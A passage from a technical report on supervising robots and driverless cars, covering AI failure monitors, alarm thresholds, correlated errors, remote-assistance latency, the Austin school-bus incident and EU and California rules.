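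Sinha and colleagues proved that if the planner finds a valid set of plans at the start, the drone stays within its safety limits and always has at least one recovery plan. Within T + 1 steps of the alarm, it also reaches whichever recovery area the language model chooses. The proof covers only the options that were open when the alarm sounded, and it assumes that the language model answers within K steps and that the planner's model of the drone's motion is right. It does not guarantee that the fast check raises the alarm or that the language model chooses well.

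In 500 simulated flights, drones using the AESOP planner always reached the recovery area that the language model had chosen. The success rate was 23 per cent with a planner that prepared recovery plans but did not allow for the model's delay, and 15 per cent with one that started planning only after detecting the danger.

The language models were less reliable. In a written test about unusual scenes an air taxi might encounter, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases, but also in 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, had rates of 52 and 46 per cent, which is close to guessing.

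The fast check did well in simulated driving scenes when it received a correct list of the objects in view. With embeddings from Mistral, a model with about 7 billion parameters, it flagged 95 per cent of the anomalies and 5 per cent of the ordinary scenes. GPT-4, asked directly, flagged 74 per cent of the anomalies and 19 per cent of the ordinary scenes.

Sinha and colleagues also tried embeddings made directly from camera images, but the results depended heavily on which scenes were stored. The false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent when the stored scenes came only from routes without anomalies, because the monitor then treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies. A fleet operator opening service in a new district could have the same problem.

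In demonstrations with a real drone, AESOP diverted the drone to a second landing box when another drone was sitting on the first. When both boxes were occupied, it made the drone hover in a holding area. A keyboard on the ground, which was not among the stored scenes, triggered the fast check, but the language model correctly let the drone land. The object detector and the embedding together took 53 milliseconds on a small computer suitable for a drone. Answers over the internet took an average of 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4, both longer than the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation.

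These models are now several generations old, so their speeds and error rates are mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful wherever a supervisor takes longer to answer than the machine can safely wait.

### Monitors of 2025 and 2026

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) evaluates Sentinel, which first appeared in 2024 and also pairs a fast monitor with a slow one. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the beginning and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. The fast monitor samples many possible plans each time, measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. The total rises quickly if a robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again.

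A robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, for example by stalling or by putting an object in the wrong place. For these cases, Sentinel sends a vision-language model the task, the time limit and the video so far, and asks whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia considers this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help.

In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, the fast part detected 99 per cent of failures with 6 per cent false alarms, and GPT-4o detected 77 per cent with 9 per cent false alarms. Together they detected every failure, with 13 per cent false alarms. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. This result is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still detect all ten about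 6 per cent of the time.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, instead trained a vision-language model specifically on robot failures. Because recordings of failures are scarce, they made most of their examples by altering recordings of successes. For example, they kept the pictures of a robot opening a drawer and changed the instruction so that the two no longer matched. The model, also called Guardian, checks a robot's plan before the robot starts and compares pictures from before and after each step. On three sets of real-world examples, its accuracy ranged from 70 to 89 per cent. A check took 0.68 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor, or 4.3 seconds if the model wrote out its reasoning first.

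Pacaud and colleagues also tested Guardian with a real robot arm, which retried a step or changed its plan when Guardian reported a failure. Adding up their results for three tasks gives the following numbers of successes in 60 attempts. In the disturbed runs, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working.

| Supervisor | Normal runs | Disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
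| The same base model without training on failures | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 44 | 38 |

The untrained supervisor helped in disturbed runs but made the robot perform worse in normal ones. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor's poor ability to tell success from failure. When it wrongly reports a failure, the robot redoes steps it had already completed.

Guardian's picture check finds a failed step only after the robot has finished it. Two other monitors try to warn earlier by predicting what a planned action will do. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out a given action. The model predicts a compressed description of the scene instead of a picture, and a second network turns the history of these predictions into a failure score. Foresight is intended for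 long tasks. In simulated household jobs that averaged more than 8,500 steps, its balanced accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best competing monitor. It runs once for each new sequence of actions, and each run took about 184 milliseconds on an H200, a more recent data-centre processor.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with two branches. A detector scores the current camera image, and a predictor estimates the score after the planned actions. Either branch can raise an alarm. In simulation with a policy called π0, the monitor detected 51 of 60 failures and raised 3 false alarms in 90 successful runs. With another policy, OpenVLA, it detected 62 of 75 failures but raised 21 false alarms in 75 successful runs. The detector took 10 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and the predictor added 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time.

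ReAP also ran live on a real two-armed robot. The detector ran on a local computer, while the policy and the predictor ran on a remote server. The researchers recorded the alarms but did not use them to stop the robot, so the test measured only whether the alarms were correct.

| Monitor | Simulation | Real robots | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 100% of failures detected, 13% false alarms (closing a box) | 100% detected, 10% false alarms, 20 runs (pushing a chair) | 14 s for an answer from GPT-4o |
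| Guardian | Task success rose from 45% to 54% | 70–89% accuracy on real-world pictures; it also intervened on a robot arm | 0.68 s, or 4.3 s with reasoning |
| Foresight | 78–94% balanced accuracy | Recorded runs only: a failed run outscored a successful one 79–93% of the time | 0.18 s |
| ReAP | 83% detected, 28% false alarms (OpenVLA); 85% and 3% (π0) | 71–90% balanced accuracy, live but without intervening | 0.01 s for the detector |
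| Hide-and-Seek | 71–89% balanced accuracy | 91–97% balanced accuracy | 0.001 s |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks, policies and processors differ. Nearly all the tests concern failed tasks, such as a dropped cube, but a robot can also injure someone while completing its task successfully. Sinha and colleagues tested hazards that no rule had named, including a leaking bleach bottle on a conveyor belt, but mostly with written descriptions and simulated scenes. The evidence for the main advantage of AI supervisors is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

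### Setting the alarm threshold

Foresight, ReAP and Hide-and-Seek all use a method called functional conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold from a set of successful runs. The software first calculates the average failure score μ(t) and its typical spread σ(t) at each time t. For each run, it then finds the largest value that

(s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

reaches at any time, where s(t) is that run's score. Finally, it chooses a number q that only a small share α of the runs exceed, and sets the threshold at μ(t) + qσ(t). Because q comes from the worst moment of each run, the chance of a false alarm during an entire successful run is at most about α. A separate threshold for each moment would allow a few false alarms at every step, and these would add up. With OpenVLA, Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 74 per cent for their detector with the whole-run method and 62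 per cent with separate thresholds.

The limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it is loose if there are few calibration runs. Agia calibrated the fast part of Sentinel for the real chair task on ten successful runs. With that many, even a threshold at the highest calibration score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11. The method does not guarantee any limit on missed failures. Agia notes that such a guarantee would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

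A software update can make the calibration invalid. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on runs of one policy, ACT, and tested it on another, π0.5. Its balanced accuracy was 52 per cent, barely above guessing, although a detector trained on π0.5 reached 82 per cent on ACT. A likely reason is that π0.5 sometimes missed an object, continued with the next one and came back later. A detector trained without examples of such recoveries could classify them as failures. An operator who updates the policy on a fleet should therefore test the supervisor again, even if the supervisor has not changed.

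### Adding the network delay

The computing times above leave out the network. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and a person comes into view 2 metres ahead. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs v²/2a = 0.72 metres to stop. The time available before it must start braking is

(2 − 0.72) / 1.2 = 1.07 seconds

In this example, the robot sends ten images a second, so the person may be in view for 0.1 seconds before the next image leaves. The example uses the network delays that Motional reported for its robotaxis, which were 300 milliseconds to the supervisor and 80 milliseconds back. The wait and the network delays therefore total 0.48 seconds, excluding computing time. The next table adds the computing times of three monitors. Researchers built all three for robot arms, so the example uses only their speeds.

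| Monitor | Computing time | Total delay | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP's detector | 0.01 s | 0.49 s | 0.58 s |
| Foresight | 0.18 s | 0.66 s | 0.40 s |
| Guardian, answer only | 0.68 s | 1.16 s | 0.09 s too late |
| Guardian, with reasoning | 4.3 s | 4.78 s | 3.7 s too late |

Without the network delay, Guardian's short answer would take 0.78 seconds, including the wait for an image, and would arrive in time. But a warehouse robot is unlikely to carry an H100. Moving the supervisor to a data centre makes larger models practical but leaves them less time to answer.

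With AESOP's approach, the robot slows down as soon as a fast on-board check detects something unusual. If the check does so after 0.1 seconds and the robot immediately slows to 0.3 metres per second, it can wait about 4.9 seconds in total before it has to brake to a stop. Guardian's slow answer would then arrive just in time. However, the robot also slows down for every harmless anomaly.

This example assumes fixed delays and leaves a margin of only 0.1 seconds. A real system has to allow for the slowest answers. In the timing test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds, so many answers took 4 seconds or longer. The researchers left open how the software should choose a fallback if no answer arrives in time.

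### When the supervisor and the machine miss the same hazard

The usual argument for a second AI system is that it catches what the first one misses. If each system misses 10 per cent of hazards, multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 per cent. This is correct only if the errors are independent. For two systems with the same miss rate p, the joint rate is

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p at 10 per cent, the joint rate is 1 per cent if ρ is 0, and the full 10 per cent if ρ is 1. In the second case, the supervisor adds nothing.

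The errors of the machine and its supervisor are likely to be positively correlated. The two may have learned from the same data, or their developers may have started from the same base model. If wheelchairs were rare in that data, both may fail to recognise one. A remote supervisor also usually depends on the machine's own cameras, so mud on a lens affects both.

Even systems that share nothing can make correlated errors, because some hazards are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two systems each miss 5 per cent of easy hazards and 55 per cent of hard ones, and one hazard in ten is hard. Each then misses 10 per cent overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both systems miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3 per cent of hazards, which is more than three times the 1 per cent found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

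A rough measurement is possible because Liu and colleagues counted how many failures each of ReAP's two branches missed and how many both missed.

| Policy | Failures | Detector missed | Predictor missed | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75 | 30 | 17 | 13 | 6.8 |
| π0 | 60 | 13 | 18 | 9 | 3.9 |

In both cases, the branches jointly missed about twice as many failures as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlations are 0.40 and 0.45. If two systems each missed 10 per cent of failures and their errors were correlated to that degree, they would jointly miss about 5 per cent.

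This is indirect evidence about a supervisor and its machine, because ReAP's branches are both monitors. They are closely related because they process images with the same network and calculate their scores with the same final component. A supervisor with a different design and its own camera might do better, while one that shares a base model with the policy might do as badly or worse. The counts are also small and come from a single training run at one threshold setting.

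A correlation of this size matters more than the joint rate suggests, because the supervisor is most needed for the hazards that the machine has already missed. With p at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.4, the supervisor would miss 46 per cent of those hazards. A supervisor that detects 90 per cent of hazards in a general test could therefore catch only about half of those the machine misses.

Operators can test whether the supervisor's errors are correlated with the machine's by showing it hazards that the machine missed and counting how many it also misses. Out of 30 hazards, the supervisor would miss about 3 if its errors were independent and about 14 if the correlation were 0.4, so even a modest collection would reveal a serious problem.

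They can also choose a supervisor that works differently from the machine. Sentinel, for example, has two parts that look for different signs of failure, so one can often catch what the other misses. In tests where the robot mostly stalled or drifted, Sentinel's fast part detected only 44 per cent of failures, because the robot's plans were consistent with one another. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93 per cent, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

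### AI and rule-based supervisors compared

| | Rule-based supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only hazards that somebody listed | Many unlisted hazards, but less reliable for tasks and places unlike its training data |
| Speed | Computing time is usually negligible next to the network delay | From about a millisecond to many seconds |
| Predictability | The same telemetry always gives the same result, and engineers can work it out in advance | Engineers can make the answers repeatable but cannot work them out in advance |
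| Proof | A pass shows that the machine met the rule, if the telemetry is accurate and complete | At best a statistical limit on false alarms, with none on missed hazards |

The main argument for AI supervision is its coverage, but that coverage is limited. When Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on tasks that were not in its training data, its balanced accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 77 per cent on familiar tasks. The best competing monitors did about as badly on the unfamiliar tasks. General models such as GPT-4 have much broader training, but they were the slowest in these tests. An operator who wants to cover unforeseen hazards therefore has to choose between a slow general model and a smaller model that may not recognise them.

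The greatest strength of rules is that they can be backed by proof. No comparable proof exists for a supervising model's answer that "this scene looks safe", so an operator should not let that answer override a rule.

Rules and an AI supervisor have different enough weaknesses to justify using both. Rules, preferably running on the machine itself, can enforce limits that engineers can write down, such as speed, position and distance. The AI supervisor can look for everything else, with authority to make the machine more cautious but not to relax a limit. If the supervisor overlooks the leaking drum, the outcome is no worse than with rules alone, and a false alarm costs the robot time.

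However, caution can also be dangerous, such as when a false alarm makes a car stop on a level crossing. AESOP deals with this by letting the language model choose only from a short list of responses that engineers have prepared and the planner has found feasible. The model can still choose the wrong response from that list.

Combining supervisors can also increase false alarms. Each of ReAP's two branches raised false alarms in 17 to 19 per cent of the successful OpenVLA runs, and together they did so in 28 per cent. Requiring both branches to agree would have reduced this to 8 per cent, but it would also have reduced the share of failures detected from 83 to 55 per cent. A sensible compromise is to let any single supervisor slow the machine down or request a closer look, but to require stronger evidence before a disruptive action such as stopping in traffic.

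## Remote commands and the limits set by delay

A remote supervisor that finds a problem or receives a request for help has to respond while the response is still useful. Advice about a closed lane may stay correct for hours, but a steering correction that arrives half a second late can make the problem worse. Much of the public evidence on remote advice and remote steering comes from the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned.

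### A request for help at Waymo

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if they could confidently proceed without it. The on-board system keeps analysing the scene after sending the request, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone answers.

Waymo's *Fleet response*, an explainer from 2024, gives the example of a construction site with unusually arranged cones. The car sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The 3D view could help the agent notice detection errors, such as a cone the software missed.

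The simplest tasks, such as checking whether the car is clean, do not involve driving. When the question is about driving, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. On one narrow, blocked street, an agent guided a car to use a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make extra room for a truck.

The on-board system then tests the suggestion against current sensor data and can follow, delay or reject it. In a video that Waymo cites, the car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it, and continues once the road is clear. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that the car rejects unsafe paths. If advice does not solve the problem, roadside staff may have to collect the car.

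An exchange between a Waymo car and a remote agent takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the network delay in both directions and the time the agent takes to respond. Waymo therefore does not use remote assistance to avoid collisions, and leaves braking and evasive steering to the car.

May Mobility and Motional use a similar procedure, in which the car can propose a plan for the agent to approve. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by March 2026, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and going round things. These figures describe only the mix of requests. According to Senator Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. None published how often its cars reject advice either, so outsiders cannot check how much protection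 the ability to reject advice gives in practice.

### Moving a car from afar

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, so that staff can move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. In its reply to the senator, Tesla also lists a short, slow "nudge" forwards or backwards among the direct commands. Waymo has built a much more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road.

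| | Waymo's reserved tool | Tesla's remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 2 mph (3 km/h) | 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Steering | Fixed angles, for a short distance | Direct control by a remote operator |
| Who may use it | Specially trained agents in the United States | Remote assistance operators in the United States |
| Use so far | Never outside training, as of February 2026 | "Rare cases", with no number given |

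Tesla's on-board system must grant access before an operator can drive. It also checks connection quality and the vehicle's health, and limits speed and acceleration. Tesla did not say what connection quality it requires. Its letter is inconsistent about how fast the vehicle can be moving when an operator takes over. Tesla writes in one answer that operators can take control at up to 2 mph, and in another that direct input is allowed only from a standstill.

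Waymo's tool falls between assistance and remote driving. A person decides that the car will move but does not steer it continuously, so the car doesn't depend on a stream of corrections sent over the network. By Shi and colleagues' definitions, the tool's classification would depend on whether the prompt goes to the planning software or straight to the controls. Waymo's letter does not specify which.

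### The latency figures and their gaps

Remote driving depends most on a fast link, but Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures. Aurora gave none either. The other five companies gave the following one-way figures in their letters or in later correspondence with the senator's office.

| Company | Typical latency, one way | Worst case, one way |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
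| Waymo, United States centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The typical values are not strictly comparable. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its values are medians, so half of its messages take longer, but the figure does not show how much longer. May Mobility's worst case is 3.6 to 5 times its typical latency. At the same ratio, the worst case for Waymo's overseas link would be around a second.

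Most of the companies also reported only network latency, which is just part of what the senator had asked about. He wanted to know how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts to deal with it, and from the person's action until the car carries it out. Of the answers in the letters, Waymo's "matter of seconds" comes closest to the complete figure.

The most public dispute concerned Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, since its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replied that Waymo's figures contradict this, because the overseas latency is two-thirds higher.

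A simple calculation supports each side at different distances. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an extra 1,000 miles (1,600 kilometres) adds only about 8 milliseconds one way, which other network delays can easily mask. The Philippines are roughly 12,000 kilometres from the western United States, which adds at least 60 milliseconds. Distance thus explains more than half of the 100-millisecond difference, and better equipment cannot remove that part while the signal travels through fibre.

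None of these latencies breaks a rule. The senator's office found no research or federal standard that identifies the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. It cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but does not specify whether that is one way or round trip. Waymo's American link takes about 150 milliseconds one way, or about 300 round trip if both directions are equally fast, so it would be near the cited latency only if that is a round-trip figure.

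### Why advice can wait longer

The companies replied that remote advice can tolerate more delay than remote driving. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on an old picture if the guidance conflicted with actual conditions. Waymo similarly argued that its on-board system keeps driving and checks each suggestion again when it arrives.

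This reply is convincing for network latency, because the agent's own time is so much longer. Suppose an agent takes 5 seconds to answer. With Waymo's typical latencies in both directions, the picture behind the answer is 5.3 seconds old when the advice reaches the car from an American centre and 5.5 seconds old when it comes from abroad. If relevant changes happen at random, once every T seconds on average, the probability that the scene has changed within A seconds is

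1 − e^(−A/T)

This depends far more on what the question is about than on where the agent sits. For a traffic signal or bus that changes every 30 seconds, it is 16.2 per cent for the American centre and 16.8 per cent for the overseas one. For cones that stay in place for eight hours, it is about 1 in 5,000 for both.

A legal limit on network latency would therefore control only a small part of the delay in remote assistance. A limit on how old the picture can be when the car acts would also cover the time the agent takes to respond, and it could be stricter for questions about things that change quickly.

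The senator's office objected that latency could decide the outcome if a car ever needed advice to escape a life-threatening situation. It also noted that several companies' cars pull over when they cannot reach their staff in time, and took this as proof that they rely on remote help. Pulling over shows that a car may need help to continue its trip, but not that it needs help to avoid a crash, as long as it can find a safe place to stop. A car on a fast road may fail to reach such a place, which is why Waymo's 2 mph tool exists.

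### Why direct control cannot

Remote driving has no such margin, because the machine keeps moving while the information travels. The distance it covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the round-trip delay.

| Speed | 300 ms round trip | 500 ms round trip | 1 second round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 4.0 m | 6.7 m | 13.4 m |
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m |
| 2 mph (0.9 m/s) | 0.27 m | 0.45 m | 0.89 m |

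The first two delays in the table are twice Waymo's one-way medians, and the third is twice May Mobility's worst case. Neither company drives its cars over these links, so the table is hypothetical. With a delay of 500 milliseconds, a car at 30 mph travels more than its own length before any response to a new obstacle arrives, while a car at 2 mph travels less than half a metre.

A remotely driven car's stopping distance includes the distance it travels during the network delay, during the operator's reaction and while braking. With a 500-millisecond round trip, a one-second reaction and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 38 metres to stop from 30 mph, 8.7 metres from 10 mph and 1.4 metres from 2 mph. Driving more slowly shortens all three parts, especially the braking distance, which depends on the square of the speed.

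Steering raises a further problem, the instability that O'Brien illustrated with a shower. Let x be the car's distance to one side of its intended line, and suppose the controller moves the car back at a speed proportional to that distance. With a delay of τ seconds around the loop, the controller responds to the position the car had τ seconds ago:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

The left side is how fast the distance is changing. The constant k, called the gain, measures how strongly the controller corrects. With k = 2 per second, an error of 1 metre produces a sideways speed of 2 metres a second. Without delay, the error would shrink to 37 per cent of its starting value in 1/k seconds, so a larger k would always mean a faster return to the line.

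With a delay, too large a k makes the car swing from side to side. To find the limit, look for the case in which the swings neither grow nor shrink, so that x follows a regular wave such as sin(ωt). The slope of that wave is largest when the car crosses the line, a quarter of a cycle after its greatest distance from it. The equation makes the slope depend on the position τ seconds earlier, so at the limit τ must equal a quarter of a cycle, or ωτ = π/2. The greatest slope of the wave is ω times its height, and the equation makes it k times its height, so ω = k. Putting the two together, the loop is stable only if

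kτ < π/2, or about 1.57

For τ = 0.5 seconds, k must stay below 3.14 per second. At exactly that value, the car would weave forever with a period of 2 seconds.

Suppose the car starts 1 metre to the left of its line. With k = 4, it swings 1.5 metres to the right, then 2.1 metres to the left, and the swings keep growing. With k = 2, it overshoots by 0.5 metres, then by 0.24 metres in the other direction, and settles. The car avoids overshoot only when kτ is at most 1/e, or 0.37, which means a gain of at most 0.74 per second. With k = 0.7, it approaches the line smoothly and is 9 centimetres away after 2 seconds.

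A low gain is acceptable only if the car moves slowly. If a driver wants to reduce an error to 37 per cent of its initial size within 3 metres, for example to pass between two parked vehicles, the ideal gain without delay is the car's speed divided by 3 metres.

| Speed | Gain needed | kτ with a 0.5-second delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 4.5 per second | 2.2 | Growing swings |
| 10 mph | 1.5 per second | 0.75 | Some overshoot, then settles |
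| 2 mph | 0.3 per second | 0.15 | Smooth return |

Tesla's 10 mph limit is therefore plausible for a link with a 500-millisecond round trip, although the margin is modest. The equation understates the lag, because a car cannot move straight sideways and must turn first. τ should also include a person's reaction time. If that adds a second, the limit on k falls to 1.05 per second, below the gain that the example needs at 10 mph.

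Human drivers look ahead and anticipate the car's movement as well as responding to the present error. They can also stop after each small manoeuvre to wait for a fresh picture, which breaks the control loop into separate steps, but they could not do this at 30 mph in traffic. Waymo's tool avoids most of the difficulty by fixing the steering angle, so the operator has no steering loop to stabilise.

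### The school bus in Austin

The companies' other safety argument is that the on-board system ignores bad advice. The best-documented test of this argument took place in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes what happened.

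At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a two-way street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the stopped bus on the far side of the road.

The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

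Senator Markey's office asked whether an outdated image or the lack of a United States driving licence might explain the mistake. The agent's location makes a missing licence unlikely, because Waymo's licence exception applies to staff abroad. Latency is also a weak explanation, because the car had stopped for the bus before its software sent the question and the signals were still active after the answer. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have hidden them. The NTSB had not explained the agent's answer in that account.

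The case contradicts the broad claim that a car will ignore any dangerous advice, but not the narrower claim that it rejects a path that would lead to a collision. The road past the bus was apparently clear, so a collision check would not have rejected the answer. The danger was that a child, for example, might step out from behind the bus, which is why the law requires drivers to wait.

There is also a more general difficulty. A car asks for advice when its own information is inconclusive, which is exactly when it has little basis for rejecting the answer. Suppose the on-board system put the probability of active signals at 60 per cent, and agents answered such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. Before the answer, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. A "No" is 49 times as likely if the signals are off as it is if they are on, so the answer divides the odds by 49:

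1.5 / 49 = 0.031

The probability of active signals falls to about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer. But a system that treats agents as this reliable will usually follow them, even though a 3 per cent chance of driving past a bus that is loading children is far too high.

A safer design could act on "Yes, keep waiting" immediately but require more evidence before acting on "No". A second agent with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce the probability to about 0.06 per cent. But two agents who look at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, so it might be better to have the car wait until it sees the stop arms fold or the bus drive away. This would cause some delay in traffic, and a car that misreads a parked bus as active could wait for a long time.

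### Earlier and later school bus incidents

Waymo cars had also passed school buses before the wrong answer in January. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, traces a series of these earlier incidents to the cars' on-board software. The software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how it predicted what other road users would do, the software determined that some cars stopped for a school bus were in the bus's way, and those cars drove on.

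Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and reported no collisions. The 12 January incident happened almost two months later, so the fix had not removed every way a car could pass a stopped bus.

The NTSB began examining another incident in Austin, in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix, according to the Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo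 says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, including whether remote advice contributed to any besides January's. If most were on-board errors, better software or more frequent requests for help might prevent them, but if several followed wrong answers from remote staff, more requests could make things worse. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

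### What the law requires

The European Union has set more specific limits on remote commands in Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, its new machinery law, which applies from 20 January 2027. The law covers autonomous mobile machinery such as warehouse robots and farm machines, but not robotaxis, because road vehicles mostly fall under separate rules. Annex III defines a "supervisory function" as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

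Where the supervisory function is relevant, the regulation limits its commands to stopping the machine, starting it and moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor, whom the regulation defines as a person, may use these commands only with a direct or indirect view of the area where the machine moves and works, and only while the protective devices are operating. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, and warn them of dangerous situations that require intervention. It must not be able to operate in autonomous mode if the supervisory function is inactive.

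The regulation sets no maximum latency, but the requirement for an accurate view implies one. A picture that is half a second old may be accurate enough for deciding to restart a stationary robot, but it might not be for moving that robot through a crowded aisle. Manufacturers will have to justify the delay they allow for each command.

California's rules for road vehicles distinguish more clearly between advice and driving. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or revised goals, and may alert it to the need to stop safely. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including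 braking, steering and acceleration. By that definition, Tesla's direct control is remote driving. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department adjusted both definitions to match SAE J3016, an engineering standard for driving automation, after companies complained that the draft did not fit industry practice.

Both definitions require a natural person, so an AI model that sent a car the same advice would not be a remote assistant under these rules, although the on-board system might treat its message the same way. If companies begin to automate this work, the definitions will not cover it.

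A company that applies to test or deploy driverless vehicles has to describe its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The description must cover:

- what triggers remote assistance and how long a response takes
- which data the remote person receives, and how they help that person understand the scene
- the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, with the tests showing that operations remain robust at those latencies
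- how the company trains its remote staff.

This would fill several of the gaps in the replies to Senator Markey, at least for the regulator. But the requirement sets no latency limit, so each company still has to propose and defend its own.

The rules also require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid any area that emergency officials close off. When a driverless heavy truck reaches a detour, the remote assistant or remote driver must follow directions from police or traffic staff. They may not choose another route using only an ordinary mapping service, which might not show whether the truck is legally allowed on the road.

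Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for latency, staff location and qualifications, and require companies to report on their remote operations. The reporting rules may prove the most useful part. A latency limit would probably not have changed the answer the agent in Michigan gave, but a count of wrong answers, and of how many the cars rejected, would show how reliably the cars reject them.

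## What a machine does when it loses contact

A machine has to detect a broken link by itself, because a warning can't reach it over that link. It then carries out its fallback, the behaviour its designers chose for times when supervision or normal operation fails. Which fallback is best depends on how quickly the machine reacts, what it can still do alone and where it is at the time.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and leases

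A watchdog is a countdown timer on the machine. Each heartbeat from the supervisor resets it, and if it reaches zero, the machine starts its fallback. The timer runs on the machine's own clock, so it works without the network.

A watchdog detects that heartbeats have stopped arriving, but it cannot distinguish between a crashed supervisor, a cut cable, a signal lost in an underpass and a jammer. It can also miss a failure if a separate program sends the heartbeats, because they may continue after the supervising program has frozen. Engineers can prevent this by having the supervising program send each heartbeat itself, and only after it has completed a round of checks.

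A heartbeat that has spent 30 seconds in a queue can also reset a simple watchdog as if it were fresh. A lease, which is a permission to operate that carries its own expiry time, solves this problem. For example, the supervisor might permit a robot to operate for the next 10 seconds and renew the permission every second. A renewal that arrives after its expiry time has no effect.

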